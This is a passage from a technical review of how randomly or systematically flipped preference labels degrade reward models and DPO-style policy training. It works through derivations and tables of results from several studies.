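| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Flipped preferences shrink large margins the most. When 30% of preferences are flipped, a pair that splits people 60 to 40 keeps about 40% of its margin, while a pair that splits them 99 to 1 keeps 18%. The fitted margin can't exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 0.85 at a 30% flip rate, however bad the rejected response is.

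This uneven shrinkage means that flipped labels no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. With clean labels, neighboring scores are 2.2 apart, so A leads C by 4.4. With 30% of labels flipped, the margin for each neighboring pair falls to 0.66, which would put A ahead of C by 1.33, but the labels comparing A and C imply a margin of only 0.82. A reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot match all three margins. If the data compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit keeps the responses in the correct order, with A about 0.5 ahead of B and 1.0 ahead of C.

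Pairwise accuracy depends only on how the model ranks the responses, so in this example flips would not reduce accuracy if data were unlimited. With limited data, they make the ranking harder to learn. Flipping 30% of the labels is like discarding 84% of the dataset, by the earlier rule that n labels with a fraction ε flipped are as informative as n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. The rule should hold fairly well here because many preference pairs contain responses of similar quality.

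### Accuracy at 30% flips

In 2024, Shen and colleagues tested the effect of flipped preferences on four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, SafeRLHF and LMSYS (votes from Chatbot Arena). They trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and concluded that flips had little effect until they reached 30–40% of the labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy.

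That range sounds better than it is. A model with a peak accuracy of 70% would still keep 71% of its peak if it learned nothing and guessed. A fairer measure is how much of the gain over chance survives:

(kept share × peak − 50%) / (peak − 50%).

Shen and colleagues tabulate the share of peak accuracy kept but show the accuracies only in graphs, so the table below assumes a peak of 70% throughout. Each cell gives the share of peak accuracy kept, followed in brackets by the share of the gain over chance kept.

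| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million weights | 89% (60%) | 95% (83%) | 95% (82%) | 93% (74%) |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90% (65%) | 95% (84%) | 95% (84%) | 94% (80%) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 79% (26%) | 93% (77%) | 95% (81%) | 85% (47%) |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 93% (74%) | 94% (78%) | 92% (73%) | 91% (67%) |

On this measure, the flips reduced what the models learned by between 16% and 74%. With a higher peak of 80%, the losses would be smaller, ranging from 12% to 56%, but the worst result would still be far from robust.

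Larger models were not more robust to flipped preferences. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did worst on three of the four datasets, while its chat version did much better on two of those, HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF. Llama 2 Chat had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly on HH-RLHF, so it may have depended less on the new labels. The table has no error bars, and one unlucky training run could also explain the low scores.

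The same paper's experiments with smaller datasets allow a rough check of the (1 − 2ε)² rule. Depending on the model, 10–25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of full accuracy. By the rule, a dataset with 30% of its labels flipped is equivalent to a clean one 16% as large, so accuracy should have stayed around 95% of its peak, but it fell to 79–93%. Flipping labels therefore did more damage than discarding the equivalent amount of data, perhaps because a model can memorize wrong labels.

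The rule predicted the losses better on SafeRLHF. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7 points on average, so cutting the data to 16% should lower accuracy by roughly 6 to 12 points. The measured losses were 6–15% of peak accuracy, or about 4 to 12 points if the peak was 80%.

Shen and colleagues also scored the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Accuracy on ordinary chat and safety held up until 40% of the labels were flipped. Most of the models were already too weak at reasoning and the harder chat questions for flips to make a clear difference.

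### Why noise can improve calibration

As the derivation predicts, the models' preference probabilities moved toward 50% as more preferences were flipped. They moved fastest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS, and Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that HH-RLHF had more wrong labels to begin with.

Noise also made the models better calibrated. For models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, expected calibration error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flipped, probably because the original model was overconfident. Suppose a model gives its preferred responses a 95% chance of winning on average, but they win only 75% of the time. If noisy training lowers its confidence to 75% and its accuracy to 70%, the gap between the two shrinks from 20 points to 5, even though the model ranks responses less accurately.

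An initially well-calibrated model would instead become underconfident, giving a 66% chance to responses that people prefer 90% of the time. A model that always predicts 50% has zero calibration error when the test includes each pair in both orders, as this test did. So lower calibration error after noisy training is not evidence that the noise did little harm.

### From no flips to pure noise

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured both accuracy and margins in reward models trained on all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels swapped at random. The reward models started from DeBERTa (86 million weights) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Wu trained each for one pass through the data, repeating every condition five times for DeBERTa and three times for Gemma.

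The average margin on test pairs fell to half its original size at about 16% flips for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. According to the derivation, this should happen at 25% flips when margins are small, and at a lower flip rate when they are large. DeBERTa's result fits this, but Gemma's margin halved later than it should for a perfectly fitted model. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more noise. The training procedure may also have affected Gemma's result, as may the curve Wu used to estimate the halfway point, since there were no measurements between 30% and 50% flips.

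Accuracy changed much less at first. These are the results for DeBERTa:

| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost (points) | Gain over chance kept | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 95% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 86% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0% | 0.15 |

The third column follows from the second because accuracy fell to chance at 50% swaps, so the clean model must have been about 17 points above chance, at roughly 67%. Wu describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged" until the margin has halved, which is fair for DeBERTa, whose margin halved at 16% swaps. By 30% swaps, however, the model had lost a quarter of its gain over chance.

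Errors in the test labels make the measured losses smaller than the true ones. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, as the earlier estimate for HH-RLHF suggests, the true losses are twice the measured ones, about 2 points with 10% of the training preferences swapped and 9 points with 30%. The share of the gain that the reward model keeps is unchanged.

Many rankings can also change even when accuracy changes little. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, but its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. About 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. With 30% swapped, 20% of rankings changed. Two models trained on the same labels with different random seeds would also disagree on some pairs, so the swaps may not have caused all of these changes.

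The models also relied more on length as noise increased. Longer responses tended to score higher even without added flips, and the correlation between length and score nearly doubled by the time 30% of the preferences were flipped. This suggests that noise weakened the preference for length less than it weakened the models' ability to detect subtler signs of quality.

At 50% swaps, the correlation with response length fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.15, by Pearson's measure, which captures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Wu reports a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. The Spearman figure still shows that a model trained on pure noise tended to rank longer responses higher. The model couldn't have learned this from labels with half their entries swapped, so the tendency probably comes from the starting model or the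 way it was trained. It may also explain why this model agreed with the one trained on clean labels on 56% of pairs instead of 50%.

These swaps came on top of the errors already in HH-RLHF. Wu estimates the existing error rate at 10–15%, because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators on about 63% of pairs, but that looks too low. If researchers and annotators make independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement implies that each is wrong about 25% of the time, which matches the estimate from reward models. The total noise rate when the margin halved would then be about 33% for DeBERTa and 41% for Gemma.

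### Flipping close pairs or clear ones

Random flips are equally likely to affect close and clear pairs, but annotators probably make more mistakes on close ones. Wu therefore also flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the highest margins or those with the lowest.

Swapping the low-margin pairs removed nearly all of the signal in both models, while swapping the high-margin pairs left most of it. DeBERTa's rankings differed from the clean model's on 40% of test pairs after the low-margin swaps, close to the 44% for pure noise. They differed on 23% after the high-margin swaps, about as often as after random swaps.

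This is the opposite of what the Bradley–Terry model suggests. Take a dataset in which 30% of pairs are clear (people prefer one response 95% of the time), 40% are intermediate (75%) and 30% are close (55%). Early in training, each pair pulls the model toward the better response with a strength proportional to 2p − 1, which is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for the three groups. If every pair teaches the model about the same qualities, the average pull is:

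| Labels swapped | Clear pairs | Intermediate pairs | Close pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 30% at random | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| All close pairs | 0.27 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.44 |
| All clear pairs | −0.27 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

Flipping the close pairs should hardly matter because people were almost evenly split on them, but flipping the pairs with a clear preference should wipe out the signal.

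Wu suggests that close pairs matter more because they drive most of the learning, but the paper does not test this or any other explanation. When its label is right, a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little further effect on training. If that label is flipped, however, the same pair has one of the largest losses in the dataset and strongly affects the model.

The result is also hard to interpret because Wu does not say which model's margins ranked the pairs, or whether a negative margin counted as low. If it did, the lowest 30% in HH-RLHF would be mostly pairs where reward models score the rejected response higher, which make up about a quarter of the dataset. Swapping those labels would make almost all of the dataset agree with the ranking model, which should strengthen the signal.

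Other researchers have found that flipping the labels on pairs of this kind helped. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked pairs by preference strength, an average of several reward models' margins. Training on the 20% of pairs with the lowest strength made a reward model worse, and flipping their labels improved its accuracy on validation data. *RLTHF* flipped the labels that a reward model disagreed with, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in the TL;DR summaries. Policies trained with DPO on the flipped labels improved more than those trained on the originals.

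If Wu instead ignored the sign and chose the pairs with the smallest gaps, the low-margin pairs were close, and the calculation above applies. Clear pairs may matter less than in that calculation, because *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* also found that a model trained only on the strongest preferences learned surface patterns. That might make swapping clear pairs less harmful, but it would not explain why swapping close pairs did so much damage. Wu's result held for both models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Until someone repeats it with a stated ranking method, it is weak evidence that errors on close pairs are the most harmful kind.

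### Errors that naturally fall on close pairs

A more realistic way to imitate human mistakes is to make errors more likely when two responses are closer in quality. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) did this with a gold reward model. If its scores for two responses differed by Δ, the simulated annotator chose the better one with probability σ(βΔ), where a higher β means a more careful annotator. Six values of β, from 10 down to 0.5, gave error rates from 5% to 38%.

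These errors do less damage than random flips at the same rate because they fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The labels are distributed as if every true score had been multiplied by β. Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 halves every margin but preserves their proportions, and A's lead over C still equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Clear pairs are also rarely mislabeled. At β = 1, a pair with a score gap of 4 has a 2% chance of a wrong label, compared with 30% under 30% random flips.

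Sun and colleagues trained small reward models on 40,000 labels at each error rate. To test each model, they had it pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt and scored its choices with the gold model. They compared Bradley–Terry training with a simpler method that labels each response separately as a winner or a loser, trains an ordinary classifier to tell them apart, and uses the classifier's output as the score.

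The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As errors increased, their performance fell more than the classifiers' did, and the classifiers were generally ahead at error rates of around 30% or more. Sun and colleagues attribute this to what each method has to learn. A Bradley–Terry model estimates the chance that one response beats another particular response, while the classifier estimates the chance that a response beats a typical opponent. The classifier's target varies less, so it is easier to learn from noisy labels, though it contains less information.

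The reward models in this study were small networks and decision trees that took as input a fixed numerical summary of each response from Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter language model. A reward model built by fine-tuning a whole language model might behave differently.

Sun and colleagues also tested close pairs by scoring ten responses to each prompt and using only the two middle-ranked ones. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to pick better responses at all, while pairing the best response with the worst worked well. Close pairs have more wrong labels under this kind of noise, and they give little information about quality even when the labels are right. Comparing responses to different prompts, which tend to be further apart in quality, greatly improved the models trained on close pairs. In this setting, the choice of pairs affects the error rate as much as the annotator's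 care does.

Scale may also still help when labels have this kind of noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The results followed the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels, but slightly less closely. The paper's theory predicts that when labels are noisy, it takes more comparisons for the trend to appear.

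### Labels that record how much better a response is

Some datasets record the strength of each preference as well as its direction. HelpSteer2, for example, uses a seven-point scale from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better), with 0 for a tie. An annotator can then get the direction right but the strength wrong.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested both kinds of error. Their reward model, built on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, learns a set of thresholds that divide the score gap into the seven levels. For the more severe noise, they replaced labels with a random draw from all seven levels. The draw lands on the opposite side of the scale three times in seven, so the share of reversed preferences is less than half the share of redrawn labels:

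| Labels redrawn | Preferences reversed | RewardBench accuracy | Gain over chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 100% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 89% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 75% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 65% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 9% |

About a third of the preferences in data that is "75% noise" are flipped, so learning from it is less remarkable than the figure suggests. The loss at that level is similar to some of the losses Shen and colleagues found when 30% of preferences were flipped.

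For the milder noise, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down. This made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 84.6% even when every label had moved. The direction of each move was random, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn, although the paper calls this noise a "systematic shift". The moves also never reversed a preference, since a label of +1 could only become 0 or +2, but a tie could become a preference for either side.

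The experiment therefore shows that the model tolerates random errors in strength. It does not test annotators who consistently lean one way, such as those who rate whichever response they read first one level too high. That habit would turn slight preferences for the other response into ties, and ties into preferences for the first. The tested model could not fully adjust to this bias, because its thresholds are symmetric around zero.

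Small differences between these results mean little. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions was 72.6% with 75% of labels shifted and 88.1% with 100% shifted. More noise is unlikely to have caused that improvement, so chance differences between training runs are probably large. The drop from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels redrawn could also be partly due to chance.

Errors in preference-strength labels can still do damage that accuracy does not measure. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a variant of DPO that uses extra labels saying which of two preferences is stronger. Flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of these extra labels made the model's margins progressively worse at matching the true strengths. Accuracy barely changed, and rose slightly in one version, because the labels saying which response was better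 were intact.

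## How sensitive is direct preference optimization to flipped preferences?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) tolerates a moderate share of randomly flipped preferences, but its performance falls quickly beyond that. In the best-known experiments, raising the share of flipped preferences by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the share was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points once it passed 40%. Flips that follow a recognizable feature of the text, such as its length, can do more damage than random flips at the same rate.

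### How a flipped pair acts on the policy

For a prompt x with chosen response c and rejected response r, the reward margin in DPO is

m = β · [log(π(c|x)/π₀(c|x)) − log(π(r|x)/π₀(r|x))],

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is its starting point. The loss is −log σ(m). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, work out what a training step does. Each pair moves the policy's parameters in the direction

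β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(c|x) − ∇ log π(r|x)].

The bracket makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−m), which we call the pair's pull, scales this effect. It ranges from near 0 when the policy strongly agrees with the label to near 1 when it strongly disagrees. Before training, π equals π₀, so every margin is 0 and every pull is 0.5.

With correct labels, this factor concentrates training on the pairs the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that language models can degenerate without it. With flipped labels, the errors gain influence as the policy learns from the clean pairs, as they do in image classifiers. Suppose 10 of 100 pairs have flipped labels, and all the pairs are so alike that a margin of m on the clean ones means −m on the flipped ones:

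| Margin on clean pairs | Pull of a clean pair | Pull of a flipped pair | Flipped pairs' share of the total pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 45% |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% |

If a fraction ε of preference labels are flipped, the gradients from correct and flipped labels cancel at a margin of ln((1 − ε)/ε), and the policy stops improving on those pairs. At 10% noise, this margin is about 2.2. Reward models have the same ceiling because they use the same loss. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* proves the result for DPO.

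A wrong label in a reward model's training data distorts the model's scores, and it affects the policy only later, through those scores. In DPO, as *PLC-DPO* points out, the error affects the policy directly. Each update on a flipped pair makes the worse text more likely.

Real pairs vary more from one to another than the pairs in the table, so flipped labels stand out less. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on preferences with known random flips, using a variant of DPO that flags pairs whose labels the policy clearly contradicts. It flagged 30–31% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the clean ones. Flipped pairs were therefore two to three times as likely to be flagged as clean ones, but the method still missed about 70% of them.

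β also affects how soon the imbalance develops. At β = 0.5, a pair reaches a margin of 2 once the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have risen by 4, which multiplies the odds by about 55. At β = 0.01, the log-odds have to rise by 200. The pulls can then stay near 0.5 for much longer, and while they do, each flipped pair roughly cancels one similar clean pair.

### Random flips from 5% to 50%

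The most systematic measurements date from 2024. Gao and colleagues started from T5-Large, a language model with 770 million weights, and fine-tuned it to summarize Reddit posts or to reply in helpful dialogues. For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. Their gold reward model, which has 11 billion weights, labeled the pairs, and they corrupted its labels in three ways:

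- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise picks the better response with a probability that rises with the score gap, as in the Bradley–Terry model.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's score before comparing the two, to imitate an inaccurate reward model.

They tested each kind of noise at ten rates between 5% and 50%, training with DPO at β = 0.5 and repeating each run 5 to 10 times.

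In every setting, the gold-judged win rate against the starting model fell as noise increased, and it fell faster at higher noise levels. Below 30% noise, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate was above 50%, but at 50% noise the policy was worse than its starting model.

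The paper's abstract mentions only the steep part of the curve, and later work often does the same. For example, *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a 30% drop for a 10% increase in flips without saying that this applies only at very high noise rates. This matters because most estimates of the noise rate in real preference data are between 20% and 40%, where the curve is just starting to steepen.

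The margin ceiling helps explain this shape. Suppose half of a model's responses are good and half are bad, and the gold model always prefers a good one. If training reaches the ceiling, the odds of a good response grow by a factor of ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β). The last column counts ties as half a win:

| Noise rate | Margin ceiling | Growth in odds at β = 0.5 | Good responses after training | Win rate against the starting model |
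|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 81 | 98.8% | 74.4% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 16 | 94.1% | 72.1% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 5.4 | 84.5% | 67.2% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 2.25 | 69.2% | 59.6% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In this example, raising the noise from 10% to 20% lowers the win rate by 2 points, while raising it from 40% to 50% lowers it by almost 10. At low noise rates, the policy produces good responses nearly every time, so a smaller margin hardly changes the win rate. The example can't match the size of the measured losses, because with only two levels of quality the win rate can never exceed 75%.

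The example also predicts a win rate of exactly 50% when half the labels are wrong, but the real policy did worse. Training on labels that carry no information still changes the policy. The starting model had learned from good summaries and replies, so arbitrary changes probably made it worse.

Gao and colleagues tried to limit the damage by raising β, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point, and by increasing dropout. A higher β generally didn't help and sometimes made the results worse, while more dropout did significant harm. The formula for the odds suggests that a higher β fails because the policy also learns less from the correct labels. At 30% noise, raising β from 0.5 to 1 reduces the growth in odds from 5.4 to 2.3.

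Luo and colleagues repeated the random-flip test in 2026 with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. A separate reward model compared each policy's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO policy trained on the original labels, so 50% here means that the flips did no harm. These are averages over three runs:

| Labels flipped | Win rate against DPO on the original labels | Points lost since the previous row |
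|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – |
| 10% | 45.9% | 4.1 |
| 20% | 41.7% | 4.2 |
| 30% | 34.5% | 7.2 |

The losses agree with Gao and colleagues' range for noise rates up to 30%, and they grow in the same way, even though the model, data, judge and comparison policy were different. β was also only 0.01, so the pattern doesn't depend on the high value used in 2024.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC

Two related methods use the same margin as DPO with a different loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss, (m − 1/2)², which aims for a margin of exactly one half. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which ignores a pair once its margin reaches 1. Differentiating the three losses shows how hard a single pair pulls toward its label:

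| Margin on the pair | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −3 | 0 |

In DPO and SLiC, the gradient of a flipped pair's loss with respect to its margin can't exceed 1 in magnitude, but in IPO it grows without limit as the policy more strongly favors the response mislabeled as worse. IPO also lowers the margins of clean pairs when they exceed one half, which prevents such strong preferences from developing.

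In the idealized case where training continues until the clean and flipped pairs balance, the three methods settle at different margins. For a group of similar pairs with 30% flipped, DPO settles at 0.85. IPO settles at (1 − 2ε)/2, which is 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it reaches with clean labels. SLiC settles at 1, the same as with clean labels, for any noise rate below 50%.

Early in training, however, the losses respond to noise in the same way, because at a margin of 0 noise multiplies the average gradient by the usual factor of 1 − 2ε under each one. They can respond differently only after the margins have moved away from zero.

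Im and Li compared the three methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They used two sets of statements from Anthropic, one testing for a desire to remove safety precautions and the other for a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents who can't communicate). The distance between the model's average representations of agreeing and disagreeing statements was 5.1 for the first trait and 18.3 for the second. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in steps of five percentage points, trained for two passes through the data and averaged ten runs.

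DPO, IPO and SLiC showed the same trends. Accuracy on the better-separated trait stayed high up to a larger noise rate, then dropped steeply toward chance at 50%. Accuracy on the other trait soon began to fall almost linearly. Among the models, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separated the statements best and tolerated the most noise, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama did worst on both. Beyond a certain distance, more separation helped little.

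These results suggest that the choice among the three losses matters less than how clearly the model can distinguish the two kinds of example. They don't show whether SLiC's theoretical advantage appears in longer training.

### What the theorem guarantees

Im and Li also proved that preference training can withstand random flips at rates of up to almost 50%, under several conditions. Their proof treats the model's internal summary of each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere. The points form two clusters whose correct answers are opposite tokens.

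The theorem requires tight clusters whose centers lie in sufficiently different directions, enough examples, and few enough training steps that the loss stays within a constant factor of its initial value. If a number γ measures how tight the clusters are, d is the number of dimensions and N is the number of examples, then the error on new examples is very likely to stay below

c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), for some constant c,

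as long as the noise rate is below one half by a gap on the order of

((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N).

The first formula does not include the noise rate, so below the limit the guarantee is the same for noisy labels as for clean ones. More data moves the limit closer to 50%, and the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² is the usual increase due to random flips, and the factor 1/γ² raises the number further when clusters are loose.

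The penalty for looser clusters can be severe. In 512 dimensions, the exponential is about 10⁻¹⁵ at γ = 1 but 0.47 at γ = 1/8, where the guarantee is almost uninformative. The factor (2 + γ)/γ is 2 at γ = 2 and 17 at γ = 1/8, so the looser clusters need roughly 70 times as much data to tolerate the same noise rate. Simulations with 512 dimensions and 100 runs per setting followed the predicted pattern.

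The theorem also implies that, for any kind of data, the expected error is 50% when half the labels are wrong and changes almost linearly just below that noise level. This is the straight decline seen in the Llama experiments.

The theorem assumes that each response is a single token and that the prompt alone determines which response is correct, whereas real preference pairs for training a chatbot contain long texts that differ in many ways. Its error counts only wrong rankings, so a policy could rank every pair correctly and still write worse responses than before training. The theorem also assumes that the flips are independent. Im and Li expect higher error if someone chooses which labels to corrupt, because the proof would then have to allow for the worst possible arrangement of flips.

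### Why the type of noise seemed not to matter

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between their three kinds of noise at the same rate, and concluded that the rate determines the outcome. This seems to conflict with Wu's finding that flips on low-margin pairs were the most harmful to reward models, because stochastic and Gaussian noise also fall mostly on such pairs but did no more harm than random flips.

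The experiments differ in how often a close pair gets the wrong label. Wu flipped every pair in the low-margin group. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the chance of a wrong label rises toward 50% as the scores get closer, but the correct label is always more likely. Their random noise is independent of the responses, and their other two kinds of noise depend only on the gold model's scores, so the labels do not consistently favor the worse text among long, formal or technical responses.

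Without such a pattern, the average signal depends only on the noise rate. If pair i has a wrong label with probability εᵢ, its expected pull at the start of training is proportional to 1 − 2εᵢ. The average over the dataset is proportional to 1 − 2ε, where ε is the overall noise rate. Stochastic noise concentrates the errors on close pairs and random noise spreads them out, but the total pull toward better responses is the same. Im and Li's theory is consistent with this, since its guarantee covers Bradley–Terry errors as well as random flips, with corrections that become negligible in large models.

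The type of noise did matter when Gao and colleagues filtered the data, keeping only pairs for which the gold model's confidence in its preference met a threshold. A threshold of 80% removed more than half of the pairs but improved the results at every rate of stochastic and Gaussian noise, because most of the wrong labels were among the close pairs it discarded. It didn't help with random noise, which is as common among clear pairs as among close ones. A threshold of 99% left too little data and worsened the results in every case. A real filter would probably work less well, because a developer wouldn't have the gold model's scores.

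### Flips that follow a feature of the text

When flips follow a learnable feature, DPO can learn the wrong preferences. Luo and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the true preference depends on a weighted sum of features, and DPO has to estimate the direction of those weights. The flips were random in one version and depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference in the other. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, DPO's estimate was off by about 22 degrees with random flips and 34 degrees with feature-dependent ones. With correct labels, the error was about 9 degrees in both versions, so the second version was not harder to begin with.

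Xu and colleagues created feature-dependent flips in real preference data. A small model scored each pair based on the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text was and the policy's implicit rewards. The researchers flipped the label of every pair that scored above a threshold. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, on two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden. The chosen and rejected responses in HH_Golden are easy to tell apart because they come from very different sources.

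The table shows pairwise accuracy on clean test labels. The "reversed" columns give the expected accuracy if the policy ranked the flipped kind of pair backwards and was otherwise as accurate as one trained on clean labels. The win rate is against the model before DPO, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

| Labels flipped | HH_Golden accuracy | If reversed | HH_Golden win rate | UltraFeedback accuracy | If reversed | UltraFeedback win rate |
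|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | – | 87.0% | 68.2% | – | 67.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 64.6% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.4% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 21.1% | 55.4% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 53.6% | 64.4% |

Accuracy stays within five points of the prediction throughout, which suggests that the policy learned to reverse its ranking for the flipped kind of pair, as the film-review classifier does for long reviews. The HH_Golden result is stronger evidence because the policy ranked 99% of pairs correctly after training on clean labels, and random flips should do little harm to a distinction that easy. Memorizing individual labels could produce similar numbers, but this is less likely because the policy saw each pair only once. Xu and colleagues didn't train on random flips at the same rates, so the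 explanation is an inference.

The win rates are harder to explain. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the win rate from 87% to 34%, although the policy still ranked more than nine in ten pairs correctly. Its responses were clearly worse than those of the model it started from. When clean pairs are this easy, their influence on training soon fades, and the flipped pairs can dominate the rest of training. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was almost as high with 40% of labels flipped as with none, even though accuracy was close to chance. The flips depended partly on length, so training may have changed the length of the policy's responses in a way the judge preferred. Chance may also have played a part, because the averages are over repeated draws of test pairs rather than repeated training runs.

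The same researchers tested two larger models on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, 20% flipped | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 65.0% | 62.9% | 56.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.4% | 62.1% | 45.8% | 35.4% |

Both models lost about nine points of accuracy between the two flip rates, and their win rates fell by 7 and 10 points. Llama's policy still beat its starting model with 40% of labels flipped, while Mistral's policy lost to its starting model with 20% flipped. The table has no results for unflipped labels, so Mistral's low win rate may be partly due to a problem with the training setup. Both models are larger than Pythia-1B and ranked pairs more accurately at the same flip rates, but they still got worse as more labels were flipped.

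## Does noise in the reward carry over to the model trained on it?

Noise in the reward carries over to the policy trained on it, but the damage depends more on the kind of errors than on their number. In one experiment, flipping 30% of a reward model's training labels lowered the policy's win rate by about 26 points. In another, reversing the rewards for 40% of the math questions lowered the policy's accuracy by only four points.

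### Picking responses with a noisy reward model

In best-of-N sampling, the simplest use of a reward model, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Wu tested this with reward models trained on HH-RLHF with up to 50% of the labels swapped. Gemma-3n-E4B, a small language model, wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu used each reward model to pick one response per prompt from sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, then scored the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels.

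Best-of-N raised the score by 0.335 when that same clean model made the choices. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and it was practically zero at 50%.

Yet the corrupted models' own scores for the chosen responses kept rising with N, even at 50% swaps. This must happen whatever the scores measure, because the highest of 64 numbers is on average larger than the highest of two. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If they also correlate with true quality at c, the quality of the chosen response rises by only about 2.3c standard deviations. A developer watching only the reward model's scores would see the same rise whether c was 0.8 or 0.

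Best-of-N gets worse only when noise changes the order of the responses, since halving every score leaves the same response on top. Smaller reward margins therefore can't explain the lost gains. In effect, the clean model also scored the responses it selected, so 0.335 probably overstates what people would notice. Wu also didn't train a policy on any of these reward models.

### Training a policy on a noisy reward model

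In reinforcement learning, smaller margins can matter too. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model π₀, the ideal policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so the policy improves less. Unlike best-of-N, training also lets the policy drift toward responses that differ from any in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores may be least reliable for those responses.

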